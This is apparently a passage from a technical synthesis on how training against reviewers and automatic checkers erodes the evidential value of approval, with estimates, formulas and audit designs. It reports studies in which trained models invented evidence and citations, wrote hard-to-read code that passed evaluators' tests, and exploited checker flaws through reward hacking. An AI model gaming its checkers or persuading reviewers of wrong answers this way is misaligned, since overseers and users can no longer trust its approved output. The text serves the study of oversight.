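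| Training | *t* | Estimated *L* | Posterior given approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 0.65 → 0.74 | 1.4 → 1.05 | 0.60 → 0.51 |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 0.55 → 0.48 | 1.35 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.42 |
| Programs | 0.66 → 0.58 | 2.2 → 1.2 | 0.54 → 0.40 |

Approval was weak evidence even before training, and afterwards it was close to worthless for the questions. With the task-specific reward model, *L* appears to have fallen below 1. This holds if more than about 22% of the answers were correct, which is a safe assumption because guessing between two options gets half of them right.

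"Not sure" counted as not approving, so part of the low *t* may come from evaluators who couldn't decide in three minutes. A ratio below 1 therefore doesn't mean that evaluators mistook correct answers for wrong ones.

The estimates combine figures that cover different sets of items. Wen and colleagues calculated *f* only on items that the model got wrong both before and after training, to compare like with like, while the error rates cover all items. Reviewers might be easier to fool on those twice-wrong items. The published totals can be used to check this. A wrong answer that gets approved counts as both an approval and an error, while a correct answer counts as exactly one of the two. The approval rate plus the error rate therefore equals the share of answers that are correct plus twice the share that are wrong but approved.

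With the general reward model, the share of answers that were both wrong and approved must have risen by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8)/2, or 9.3 points. About half of all answers were wrong, so the false approval rate among all wrong answers rose by roughly 17 points instead of 23.5. The same calculation gives about 22 points for each of the other two runs, compared with reported rises of 24.1 and 18.3. The restricted comparison therefore did not create the rise, and using these recalculated figures gives about 1.05, 0.73 and 1.3 for the three final values of *L*.

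Sampling error is a bigger worry. Each reported value of *f* rests on roughly 100 items, so it could easily be off by five points. The same starting model for the questions had a false approval rate of 46.7% in one comparison and 41.0% in the other, because the two comparisons used different sets of jointly wrong answers. Rises of 18 to 24 points are too large for sampling error to explain, but a final *L* of 1.05 can't be told apart from 1.

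### Why were the wrong answers more convincing?

Wen and colleagues used the reasons evaluators gave for their verdicts to work out what had changed. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. One began by defending option A and ended by defending option B. After training, the arguments defended the same answer throughout. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but the earlier evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the later evidence included plausible statistics and quotations.

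The programs changed in a similar way. Evaluators often looked first for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model wrote less of it. It also wrote programs with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Some evaluators couldn't follow the code, so they ran a handful of tests instead, which the programs tended to pass. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but was so clearly laid out that the evaluator found the mistake. The trained model's program for the same problem passed 26.8% of those tests, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

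The evaluators could still catch the old kinds of flaw, but those flaws had become rarer. Wrong answers of the kind evaluators approve became more common relative to those they reject, by a factor of about 2.7 in both question runs and 2.2 in the program run. These factors are the *k* of the reweighting formula. They are modest, but the evaluators' accuracy was already low. The pattern resembles repackaging, in which soundness stays fixed and only the form adapts, but repackaging would also raise *t*, and the estimated *t* rose in only one of the three runs.

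To find out whether the training method or the reward was responsible, the researchers trained comparison models that were rewarded only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness went up, and the false approval rate rose much less than before. The programming result is more informative because evaluators there also became better calibrated. On the question-answering task, the reward ignored the quality of the argument, and the explanations were so unconvincing that many evaluators chose "not sure". Bad arguments seldom mislead anyone, but they also lead evaluators to approve fewer correct answers.

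The researchers also tried to detect the flawed programs without human reviewers, using a classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. In earlier work, this kind of classifier had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it. The classifier did little better than chance on the programs from the RLHF experiment.

### Did faults in the training cause the result?

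Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard practice, but Chandna and colleagues examined the code and dispute this. The training code cut each passage off at a fixed length, and in about 86–88% of cases the remaining text did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

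If only 12–14% of the questions are answerable from the text, a model that gets all of those right and guesses the rest will be right about 57% of the time. Real improvement was therefore nearly impossible, whatever the reward. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, each resulting model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Such a model can still learn to write a better argument for the letter it gives.

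They then repaired the setup for the general reward model by giving the full passages to both the language model and the reward model, replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and having the language model reason before answering. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

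According to the critique, the original researchers replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real reviewers are also short of time and can't check every answer against a long document. That is true of much human review, but the original article did not mention that the passages were missing or cut, and a developer who noticed that the model couldn't see most of the text would normally fix it. The question-answering result is therefore weak evidence of what RLHF usually does.

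The experiment is better evidence about reviewers, because the faults in training don't explain away the evaluators' verdicts. The evaluators had the complete passages and a financial reason to be right. They still approved 65–70% of the wrong answers, up from 41–47%, after the generator had learned to argue better but not to answer better. The faults made the experiment a fairly clean test of what happens when soundness can't improve.

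In the repaired version, by contrast, the generator has a way to get better. Even with *L* at 1, an approved answer would be 72% likely to be correct, compared with an estimated 60% for approved answers in the original experiment before any training. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows what happened to *f* in their version. The 28% of answers that were wrong might have been more or less convincing than the old mistakes.

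The critique is weaker for the programs. The training setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens (units of text slightly shorter than a word), which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. But most of the problems were complete, and Chandna and colleagues did not retrain a model on this task. The fall in *L* from about 2.2 to 1.2 therefore stands, though it comes from ten students and a reward based on two tests rather than human verdicts.

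Both experiments were small by current standards. The original models were from 2023 and had 7 billion parameters, and the reviewers had only minutes for each answer. More capable models may make mistakes that are harder to catch, as in Zhou and colleagues' comparison. Longer reviews would presumably lower *f* at the start and might leave the generator with fewer flaws to exploit.

### What other studies of trained approval have found

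In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied advice whose quality becomes clear only later. A chatbot helped customers choose between three products, and the customers rated the conversation before finding out whether their purchase suited them. As the chatbot was trained on these ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the benefit to customers fell below zero. Buying nothing scored zero and buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1, so the average customer would have been better off buying nothing. One trained model told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

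Another language model simulated the customers whose ratings were used for training, so these results do not measure how often people are fooled. They do isolate the cause, because the same training methods raised both satisfaction and benefit when the simulated customers learned the outcome of their purchase before rating the conversation. In the researchers' study with human participants, people also did better and were more satisfied with the chatbot trained on these later ratings.

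*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related effect in a similar shopping test. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses earned the highest satisfaction rating, but the model made more unverified claims and more often misled with selectively chosen truths. A count of misleading statements can't be converted into *f* because it doesn't measure how many of them the evaluators believed.

Theory helps explain why the original experiment and its repaired version had different results. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that mild training on a reward makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief if, among the model's answers before training, those that agree earn a higher average reward than those that correct the mistake. The same reasoning applies to any trait of an answer, including a persuasive argument for the wrong option. A reward model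 without the passage can judge answers by little except their persuasiveness, so training increases persuasiveness. If the reward model has the passage, correct answers can also earn higher rewards.

Their result also implies that a small training trial may mislead. Under stronger training pressure, rare answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh the average, so a tendency that declined at first may start to grow. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and the models' behaviour shifted in the predicted direction.

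*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested citations, which reviewers seldom check, by putting 900 questions to twelve versions of openly available models, some before and some after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% before this training and 56.7% after it. A simple program that scored answers only on surface features of their citations, not on whether the citations existed, rated the trained versions' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

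Naboulsi does not claim that approval caused the change. Later models are also better at following instructions, and a model that supplies citations on request will invent some when it doesn't know any. The study also predicted, before any data came in, that invention would increase most where the temptation was greatest, but it did not.

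## What happens to approval by automatic checkers during training?

In the programming half of Wen and colleagues' experiment, the reward came from two simple tests, not from people. This setup is a small example of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program determines the reward. The model writes several answers to a question, and the program compares each one with an answer key or runs it against tests. Training then makes approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics and code, where such checks are easy to run.

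An automatic checker usually applies the same rule during training, so any change in its false approval rate comes from the model's output and not from a tired or careless reviewer. Researchers can also build small tasks in which they know whether every answer is right, and measure the rate throughout training.

### Three groups of answers

Moya and colleagues divide a model's answers into correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. They assume that the checker approves every correct answer, so *t* is 1 and all rejected answers are wrong. If *p*, *E* and *R* are the shares of the three groups, then

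*f* = *E*/(*E* + *R*) and *L* = 1/*f* = 1 + *R*/*E*.

An approval is evidence only while the model still makes errors that the checker rejects. Training makes those errors rarer, so *L* falls unless the errors that the checker accepts decline by at least the same proportion.

The posterior depends only on the approved answers, whose odds of being correct are *p* to *E*. Moya and colleagues track the logarithm of *E*/*p*, which is the log-odds that an approved answer is wrong, so the posterior falls as this value rises.

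### What makes accepted errors gain on correct answers?

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers. For each group of answers, there is a direction of change in the parameters that raises the group's probability fastest. Call these directions **c** for correct answers, **e** for accepted errors and **r** for rejected answers. The reward is the same for both accepted groups, so training moves the parameters along

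*A*(1 − *A*) × [(1 − *q*)**c** + *q***e** − **r**],

where *A* is the approval rate, *p* + *E*, and *q* is the share of approvals that are errors. Training moves toward each accepted group in proportion to how common it is, and away from the rejected group.

Accepted errors gain on correct answers if this movement favours **e** over **c**. The expression in brackets can be rewritten as (**c** − **r**) + *q*(**e** − **c**). Multiplying it by **e** − **c** gives the rate at which the log-odds change:

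*A*(1 − *A*) × [(**e** − **c**)·(**c** − **r**) + *q*|**e** − **c**|²].

The dot stands for a product that is positive when two directions broadly agree and negative when they broadly oppose each other.

The two terms are the forces described earlier. Moya and colleagues call the first correctness-to-hack leakage, which is positive when learning to give correct answers favours accepted errors even more than correct answers. For example, suppose most rejected programs crash, and a program that only prints the expected outputs crashes less often than a real solution. Learning to avoid crashes then helps the fake program more than the real one.

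The second term, hack bias, is never negative, and it grows with the errors' share of approvals. In the simplest case, with one question, one answer of each kind and a separate parameter for each answer, the rate is *R*(*E* − *p*). The accepted answer that starts out more common becomes even more common relative to the other, whereas the reweighting formula would keep their ratio fixed.

The two terms explain the earlier simulation results. All three runs began with an approval rate of 2/3 and a leakage of −1. The hack bias began at 4*q*, so the errors' share of approvals grew at first only if that share started above 25%.

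| Errors' share of approvals at the start | *p* | *f* | *L* | Leakage plus bias | Correct answers during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.17 | 6.0 | −0.6 | Rise |
| 30% | 0.47 | 0.38 | 2.7 | +0.2 | Rise, then fall |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2.0 | +1.0 | Fall |

*L* begins to fall even in the 10% run. By the formulas above, rejected answers initially decline about four times as fast as accepted errors, so each approval becomes weaker evidence even though the posterior improves.

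Runs with the same starting rates can turn out differently. Moya and colleagues repeated the 30% run with different rejected answers but the same accepted ones. *L* began at 2.7 each time. Correct answers declined early when the leakage began at +1, late when it began at −1, and not at all over the range tested when it began at −3. The errors a checker catches can therefore affect how fast the errors it misses spread.

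### When approval rises and correctness falls

Since *p* = *A*(1 − *q*), correct answers become less common exactly when

*A* × (rate of increase of *q*) > (1 − *q*) × (rate of increase of *A*).

The left side is how much correct approvals, as a share of all answers, fall because errors make up more of the approvals. The right side is how much they rise because the checker approves more answers. Suppose the checker approves 80% of answers and 30% of those are wrong. If the approval rate rises by one point and the error share stays the same, correct approvals rise by 0.7 points. An increase in the error share to about 30.9% would cancel that gain.

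The formulas assume very small, exact training steps, so Moya and colleagues also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, by ordinary methods. The model had to turn six digits into a twelve-digit answer by following a table of rules. The checker looked only at the answer's last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two digits and wrong elsewhere. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers.

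Over 20 rounds of training on the checker's verdicts, the approval rate on test questions rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. *L* fell from 1.8 to 1.01, and the posterior probability that an approved answer was correct fell from 0.44 to 0.02. The pattern was the same in all five runs, and in five more that started from a different mixture. Because the researchers planted the error and made it common, the experiment shows that such a collapse can happen in real training but doesn't measure how often it does.

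### What a complete record of verdicts can't reveal

An alarm based only on verdicts cannot distinguish a run with accepted errors from one without them, as explained in the earlier discussion of audits. For example, each of the three simulated runs started with an approval rate of 2/3, which is compatible with any *f* from 0 to 0.67.

Knowing that errors exist isn't enough to identify them. To prove this, Moya and colleagues imagine swapping the labels on the approved answers, so that correct answers become errors and vice versa. The checker still approves the same answers, so the record doesn't change. But any guess about whether a particular approved answer is correct will be right under one labelling and wrong under the other.

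The record also cannot guarantee a safe way to reduce the errors. If a change in training makes accepted errors rarer under one labelling, it makes correct answers rarer under the other. This applies to common precautions such as penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The penalty limits how common accepted errors can become, but does not determine whether they increase or decrease.

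Moya and colleagues also tested a penalty that steers training toward regions where the reward changes slowly. Without the penalty, accepted errors never declined during the recorded period. With the penalty at its strongest setting, training succeeded less than a quarter of the time in reducing accepted errors without losing correct answers. Under the swapped labels, training achieved this 100% of the time without the penalty and never at the strongest setting, so someone tuning the penalty would need to know which labelling was true.

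These are limits on what the record can guarantee. A person who understands the task can often rule out some labellings by reading the answers, but this requires knowledge that isn't in the checker's verdicts.

### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues add this missing knowledge by auditing some of the approved answers. Their correction works as follows:

1. Choose approved answers at random and find out whether each one is correct.
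2. From the errors found, estimate which change in the parameters would make accepted errors more common. If the audit covers a quarter of approvals, each error counts four times to stand in for those it missed.
3. Remove any part of that change that would affect the overall approval rate.
4. Move the parameters the opposite way while training continues.

The third step protects correct answers. If the correction does not change the approval rate, any probability it takes from wrong answers that the checker accepts must go to correct answers. Accepted wrong answers then decline if the correction is stronger than the effect of the checker's rewards.

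The language model that had collapsed to 2.2% correct did far better with this correction.

| | *p* | Approval rate | *f* | *L* | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on verdicts | 0.305 | 0.695 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| After training, no audits | 0.022 | 0.994 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| After training, every approval audited | 0.972 | 0.989 | 0.61 | 1.6 | 0.98 |
| After training, a quarter of approvals audited | 0.952 | 0.995 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 0.96 |

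Auditing a quarter of approvals took 72 audits per run on average, compared with about 293 for auditing them all. The third step mainly made the model improve faster. Without it, the model was 65.6% correct after five rounds instead of 85.0%, but its final score was slightly higher, at 98.4%.

The correction restored the posterior probability that an approved answer is right, but it did not restore the likelihood ratio. Approved answers are trustworthy afterwards because the model is nearly always right, and an approval still adds little evidence. The last two values of *L* are rough because they rest on about 18 and 31 wrong answers across all five runs. The audits in this experiment were always right. Mistaken audits, or a kind of answer that nobody audits, would weaken the correction.

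### Does training inherit a checker's errors or amplify them?

Researchers disagree about where a trained model's errors that the checker accepts come from. Some think the model already made these errors before training, and training only removes the errors the checker rejects. Others think training makes the accepted errors more common relative to correct answers.

Theory supports inheritance when training reaches the reweighting formula's ideal result. Practical evidence is mixed. *Checking the Checkers*, which covers 58 studies, describes one in which a leaky set of programming tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points compared with a repaired set. Accuracy on separate problems differed by only 0.2 points, and wrong programs that passed did not become more common over 800 steps.

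Another study in the synthesis found that training amplified exploitation of the checker in some models. Researchers first trained six models on worked solutions, 1.2% of which exploited the checker. During later training on the checker's verdicts, two of the six began to exploit it within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. The other four exploited it little or not at all.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li and colleagues investigated what decides between the two outcomes. They trained a tiny language model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems with 100 possible answers each, so they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly. For each problem, the checker approved the right answer and one wrong one. This checker would always have an *f* of about 0.01 and an *L* of about 99 if tested on random wrong answers. They varied only how many problems shared the same accepted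 wrong answer, from one to all 64.

Before training, about 13% of approvals were wrong, averaged over the problems. The table gives the average change in that share, in percentage points.

| Training method | Accepted on one problem | Accepted on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Main setting | −10.4 | +2.8 |
| Same method, steps three times as large | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| Learning from eight sampled answers at a time | −10.3 | +66.3 |

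The 2.8-point rise in the main setting is smaller than its standard error of 5 points. Half of the ten runs ended below the starting share, and one run that collapsed raised the average. The difference between the columns is more reliable than the sign of any one figure. Wrong approvals ended higher for widely shared errors in every training setup Li and colleagues tried, except at step sizes so large that training broke down. Large enough steps amplified even an error accepted on a single problem.

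To check that sharing a model across problems was the cause, the researchers gave each problem its own copy, so that learning on one problem couldn't affect another. The number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer then made almost no difference. When all 64 accepted it, the separate copies reduced wrong approvals by 9 points and ended up 96% accurate.

A problem also has more influence on whether a wrong answer spreads if the model often gives that answer there. In a further test, the model initially gave the same wrong answer about equally often on every problem, and training suppressed it even when the checker accepted it on half of them. In the main experiment, the model gave the wrong answer mostly where the checker would approve it, so there were few rejections to suppress it.

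A checker's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much training will exploit its errors. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed equal numbers of accepted wrong answers. One removed a wrong answer that the checker accepted on every problem, and the other removed wrong answers that it accepted on only one problem each. With the larger steps, the first repair left the model 38 points more accurate than the second. With the smaller steps, the gap was 8 points, most of which also appeared without any sharing between problems. The checker's reward stayed at 97% or higher in every case, so it could not be used to tell which repair had worked.

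A penalty for moving away from the original model can bring back inheritance, but that isn't always an improvement. When the checker accepted errors on a single problem, a strong penalty stopped training from suppressing those errors, and accuracy fell from 98% to 82%.

Li and colleagues suggest that earlier studies disagree because the errors they studied differed in how widely they were shared across tasks. The leaky programming tests had different gaps for each task, while in the study with the six models a single trick worked on every task. This explanation is plausible but untested, since nobody has measured how widely errors were shared in those studies. Li and colleagues' own experiment used a model with about 100,000 parameters and errors that the researchers had planted.

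### Training with an exact standard alongside the checker

Most studies judge a trained model by occasional tests because nobody knows the true quality of each output. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can calculate that quality. A set of rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role, and a language model has to explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can work out exactly which features caused each decision.

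The researchers then trained models with about four billion parameters against deliberately flawed checkers, while the exact program scored every explanation in the background. The checkers mostly give graded scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, so *L* applies only by analogy. A related measure is the selection error, the chance that a checker prefers the worse of two explanations. A selection error of 0.5 corresponds to *L* = 1.

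The true score started at 0.731. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs.

| The checker's flaw | Selection error before training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Confuses some related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% at random | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% at random | 0.308 | 0.641 |
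| Checks that the explanation includes the relevant features, but not that it leaves out others | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Checks that the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |

Random misreading and one-sided checking reduced the true score by similar amounts, but they distorted the checker's score in opposite directions. With 15% misreading, the checker's score ended below the true one. The two one-sided checkers ended with scores of 0.974 and 0.940 for explanations whose true scores were 0.692 and 0.667. Both models had learned to cite more features, which those checkers never penalised.

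The checker that looked only at the decision failed in another way. It soon gave every explanation full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. With *t* and *f* both at 1, a human reader would learn nothing from its approval either.

Some inaccurate checkers did no harm. One used an outdated set of rules and scored explanations far too low, but it still ranked them in nearly the right order. The models trained with it ended at 0.875 and 0.840, about as good as those trained on exact scores. The single run that used a language model as the checker also ended with a good score, 0.865.

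Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the work with other software, models and settings. The checker that tested whether the cited features were enough reduced the true score, relative to exact scoring, in all ten repetitions, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The loss was between 0.02 and 0.10 in the repetitions, compared with about 0.22 originally, and none of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the difference.

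### Which errors lower the likelihood ratio?

Purely random errors don't make *L* fall during training, as shown earlier, because no kind of wrong answer passes more often than another. Training can succeed even when such errors are common enough to keep *L* low. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-7B improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500 when the reward was reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 76% when the reward was always right. On average, *t* was 0.6 and *f* was 0.4, so *L* was 1.5. Training can work with such weak evidence because it combines thousands of verdicts, but a person with a single verdict can't do the same.

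According to a theoretical analysis in the synthesis, learning slows as *t* − *f* shrinks, stops when it reaches zero (where *L* is 1), and reverses below zero. In practice, tolerance for wrong rewards varies. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed the reward for 30% of questions, although *t* − *f* was still 0.4. In another study, reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3 to 5 points.

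False approvals that repeat are different because the model can learn to produce what earns them. In one study in the synthesis, researchers planted errors in a checker, each of which made it wrongly approve answers with a certain feature. The damage depended on how often the model already produced the feature and how much extra reward it brought. One error reduced accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without it. With another, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A third worked only half the time, and the feature it rewarded did not spread because the extra reward was too small.

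Checkers with natural flaws can fail in the same way. When a language model served as the checker for math problems, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly by settling on one kind of worthless output within about 170 steps. The runs differed only in their random choices, so a developer who tried this once would have had an even chance of seeing no problem.

*L* can also fall even if accepted errors don't become more common. A model may learn to answer correctly in most cases where the checker used to reject its answers, but keep making the errors the checker accepts, like the engineer who stopped making the flaws that the reviewer could catch. The leaky programming tests may have had this milder effect.

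False rejections can have the opposite effect. If a checker rejects correct answers because of their format, the model can learn to use a format the checker accepts. This raises *t*, and also raises *L* unless *f* grows at least in proportion. The synthesis includes cases of models adapting this way, but the false rejections also slowed learning and could leave the final model less accurate.

The evidence on all these effects comes from a narrow range of training. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, most of the tasks were mathematical, and few models had more than 32 billion parameters. None of these studies trained models on long tasks that involve tools. For those tasks, the synthesis found only tests of the checkers. In one test, an automated search found a wrong program that passed the checker for 28.5% of the sampled software-repair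 tasks.

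## How can the false approval rate be measured while the generator keeps changing?

Most of the experiments so far had an answer key, or a program that could calculate the quality of every answer. Someone who relies on a reviewer usually has only the verdicts, which directly show just the approval rate, *A*. This rate combines approvals of sound proposals with approvals of flawed ones:

*A* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

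One equation can't determine three unknowns. Suppose that 30% of proposals are sound and the reviewer approves 34% of all proposals. These figures fit a true approval rate *t* of 0.9 and a false approval rate *f* of 0.1, which make *L* 9. They also fit *t* and *f* both being 0.34, which makes *L* 1. *L* could be as high as 17.5, if the reviewer approves every sound proposal, or as low as 0, if the reviewer rejects every sound proposal.

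Someone has to check some of the proposals by another method to measure the false approval rate. A longer record of verdicts isn't enough, given the proof that training records cannot reveal accepted errors.

### Solving the equation with old error rates

A common shortcut is to check one batch of proposals, measure *t* and *f* on it, and put each new approval rate *A* into the earlier formula for the prior, (*A* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*). Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models that grade other models' answers.

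The correction works only while *t* and *f* do not change. The table applies the running example's original rates, 0.9 and 0.1, after the generator has adapted in each of the three ways described earlier.

| | Approval rate | True prior | Prior estimated from the old rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 34% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Repackaging | 67% | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Filtering | 84% | 0.67 | 0.92 |
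| Shortcuts | 96% | 0.16 | 1.08 |

The estimate rises with the approval rate whether or not the proposals have improved. Only the last row is visibly wrong, because its estimate is above 1 and a prior can't be. Apart from sampling error, an approval rate above the old *t* or below the old *f* shows that the old rates no longer hold, but they may also have changed when the approval rate is between them.

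Using error rates measured on another generator causes the same problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this with biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The language model Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the model judging their answers, Mistral Large, approved Gemma's 12.7 points less often. Correcting both approval rates with the same error rates put Gemma even further behind, by 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3).

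The judge was better at telling right from wrong in Qwen's answers (*t* − *f* was 0.38) than in Gemma's (0.09), so no single pair of rates could suit both. Separate rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval then ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. The correction divides by *t* − *f*, so when that difference is small, a slight error in the rates causes a large error in the estimate. Fiedler got the direction right with a method that starts from each model's audited accuracy and uses the judge only to refine it, but it overstated Gemma's lead, putting it at 14.9 points.

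### Estimating the likelihood ratio from two audits

The two audits described earlier estimate the posterior from a random sample of approved proposals and the prior from a random sample of all proposals. Dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds gives *L*. If 80% of approved proposals and 70% of all proposals are sound, the odds are 4 and 2.33, so *L* is about 1.7.

This estimate needs many audits. With 100 of each kind, the 95% interval for *L* runs from about 0.9 to 3.3, so approval might be no evidence. With 400 of each kind, the interval runs from 1.2 to 2.4.

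Auditing rejected proposals is more efficient. If the reviewer approves 70% of proposals in this example, 47% of the rejected ones must be sound. Auditors who check 100 approved and 100 rejected proposals can weight the results by the known approval rate to estimate the prior. Their interval for *L* is about 1.3 to 2.2, narrower than the other design gives with four times as many audits.

Someone who only has to decide whether to trust approved proposals can skip the prior and audit only approvals. Suppose auditors check 60 approvals and find no flaws. If 5% of approvals were flawed, the chance of this result would be 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 0.05. The auditors can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 5% of approvals are flawed. When audits find no flaws, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of audits.

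| Audited approvals, none of them flawed | Upper limit on the flawed share |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single flaw among the 60 would raise the limit to about 8%.

These limits apply only to the generator that produced the audited proposals. If the auditors spread 60 checks evenly over three weeks and the generator changed each week, only 20 of the checks apply to the current version, so its limit is 14%. A generator can also change quickly. The collapse in Moya and colleagues' experiment took only 20 rounds of training, so an average over those rounds would have been accurate for very few of them.

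A clean audit of approvals also gives little information about *f*. Suppose a reviewer approves half of all proposals, and 95% of the approved ones are sound. Then *f* is 0.05 and *L* is 19 if the prior is 0.50, but *f* is 0.5 and *L* is 1 if the prior is 0.95.

Measuring *f* gets harder as the generator improves, because it requires flawed proposals and these become rarer. If 5% of proposals are flawed, auditing 1,000 at random turns up about 50 flawed ones. If the reviewer approved half of those 50, the estimate of *f* could be off by about 14 percentage points in either direction.

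### Why planted flaws can give too low a figure

Another way to measure the rate is to plant flaws in good proposals and count how many of these proposals the reviewer approves. This needs no audit, since whoever planted the flaws knows where they are. But the planted flaws don't come from the generator, so the measured rate can be far too low for its current proposals, as it can be in a retest on an old mix of flaws.

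Planted flaws can also make the false approval rate look too high, if they are subtler than the generator's own flaws. With an adapted generator, the estimate is more likely to be too low, since the reviewer misses most of the flaws that remain. Like old proposals, planted flaws can still show whether the reviewer has become careless.

Old measurements share this weakness, even when they come from real proposals. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for judging whether robots have done their tasks well, from human ratings to learned scoring models. Developers usually test such a checker on a fixed set of recorded attempts and report how often it agrees with people. That agreement rate may not hold even for a slightly different kind of recording. One checker's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between real and simulator-generated video of the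 same tasks.

Wan and colleagues distinguish between using a checker to choose among attempts made without access to its scores and using it as a reward in training. An average error rate may be good enough for choosing among attempts. But training favours whatever scores highly, so a rare type of failure that the checker accepts can become common. All the agreement rates in the survey came from attempts that nobody had optimised against the checker, so they overstate its value as a reward.

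The survey recommends measuring the checker's error on attempts from both the first and last versions of the trained robot controller, using the same labelling method for each. The difference shows how much training has increased the error. The survey also recommends searching for failures that the checker accepts. This search can find such failures before the generator produces them, but it can't measure *f* because it doesn't show how often the generator will produce them.

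### Checkers held out from training

Auditing every version of a generator by hand takes a lot of work. It takes less work to keep some automatic checkers out of training and use them to recheck the outputs that the training checker approved. If the generator has really improved, its outputs should pass these checkers too, but they should do worse if it has only learned the training checker's weaknesses.

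Wan and colleagues propose reporting the share of approved attempts that a panel of such checkers rejects at each stage of training. They also suggest dividing the panel's measured improvement by the training checker's. If the score rises 30 points by the training checker's measure and 6 by the panel's, the panel confirms a fifth of the gain. Researchers have not yet made these measurements for learned checkers in robotics.

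Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to answer medical and science questions. A checker decided which criteria on each question's list the answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Some runs used a weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The held-out panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

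Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training checker had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training checker | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These figures are the share of new approvals that were flawed, not the false approval rate. Part of the rise may come from the order in which the model learned. If it met the easy criteria early, the remaining ones were less likely to be met, so a larger share of later approvals would be wrong even if *f* stayed constant. The strong checker's flat results suggest that this doesn't explain the whole rise. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical test, also point to a real loss of quality. The model trained with the weak checker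 scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong checker kept improving.

Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues measured a "false positive" figure of 10.3% for the weak checker on the medical questions. This figure is easy to mistake for *f*, but it is a share of all the checker's judgements, including those on criteria that the answers met. *f* was 0.21 if the answers failed half of the criteria, and 0.52 if they failed a fifth.

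A held-out panel can also miss the same errors as the training checker. The weak checker made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types were nearly the same. Both gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or was only on the right topic. The panel members may sometimes do the same. They agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agreed with each other, which still leaves many disagreements. The reported figures are conservative because they count only unanimous rejections, so one lenient panel member is enough to keep an error out of the count.

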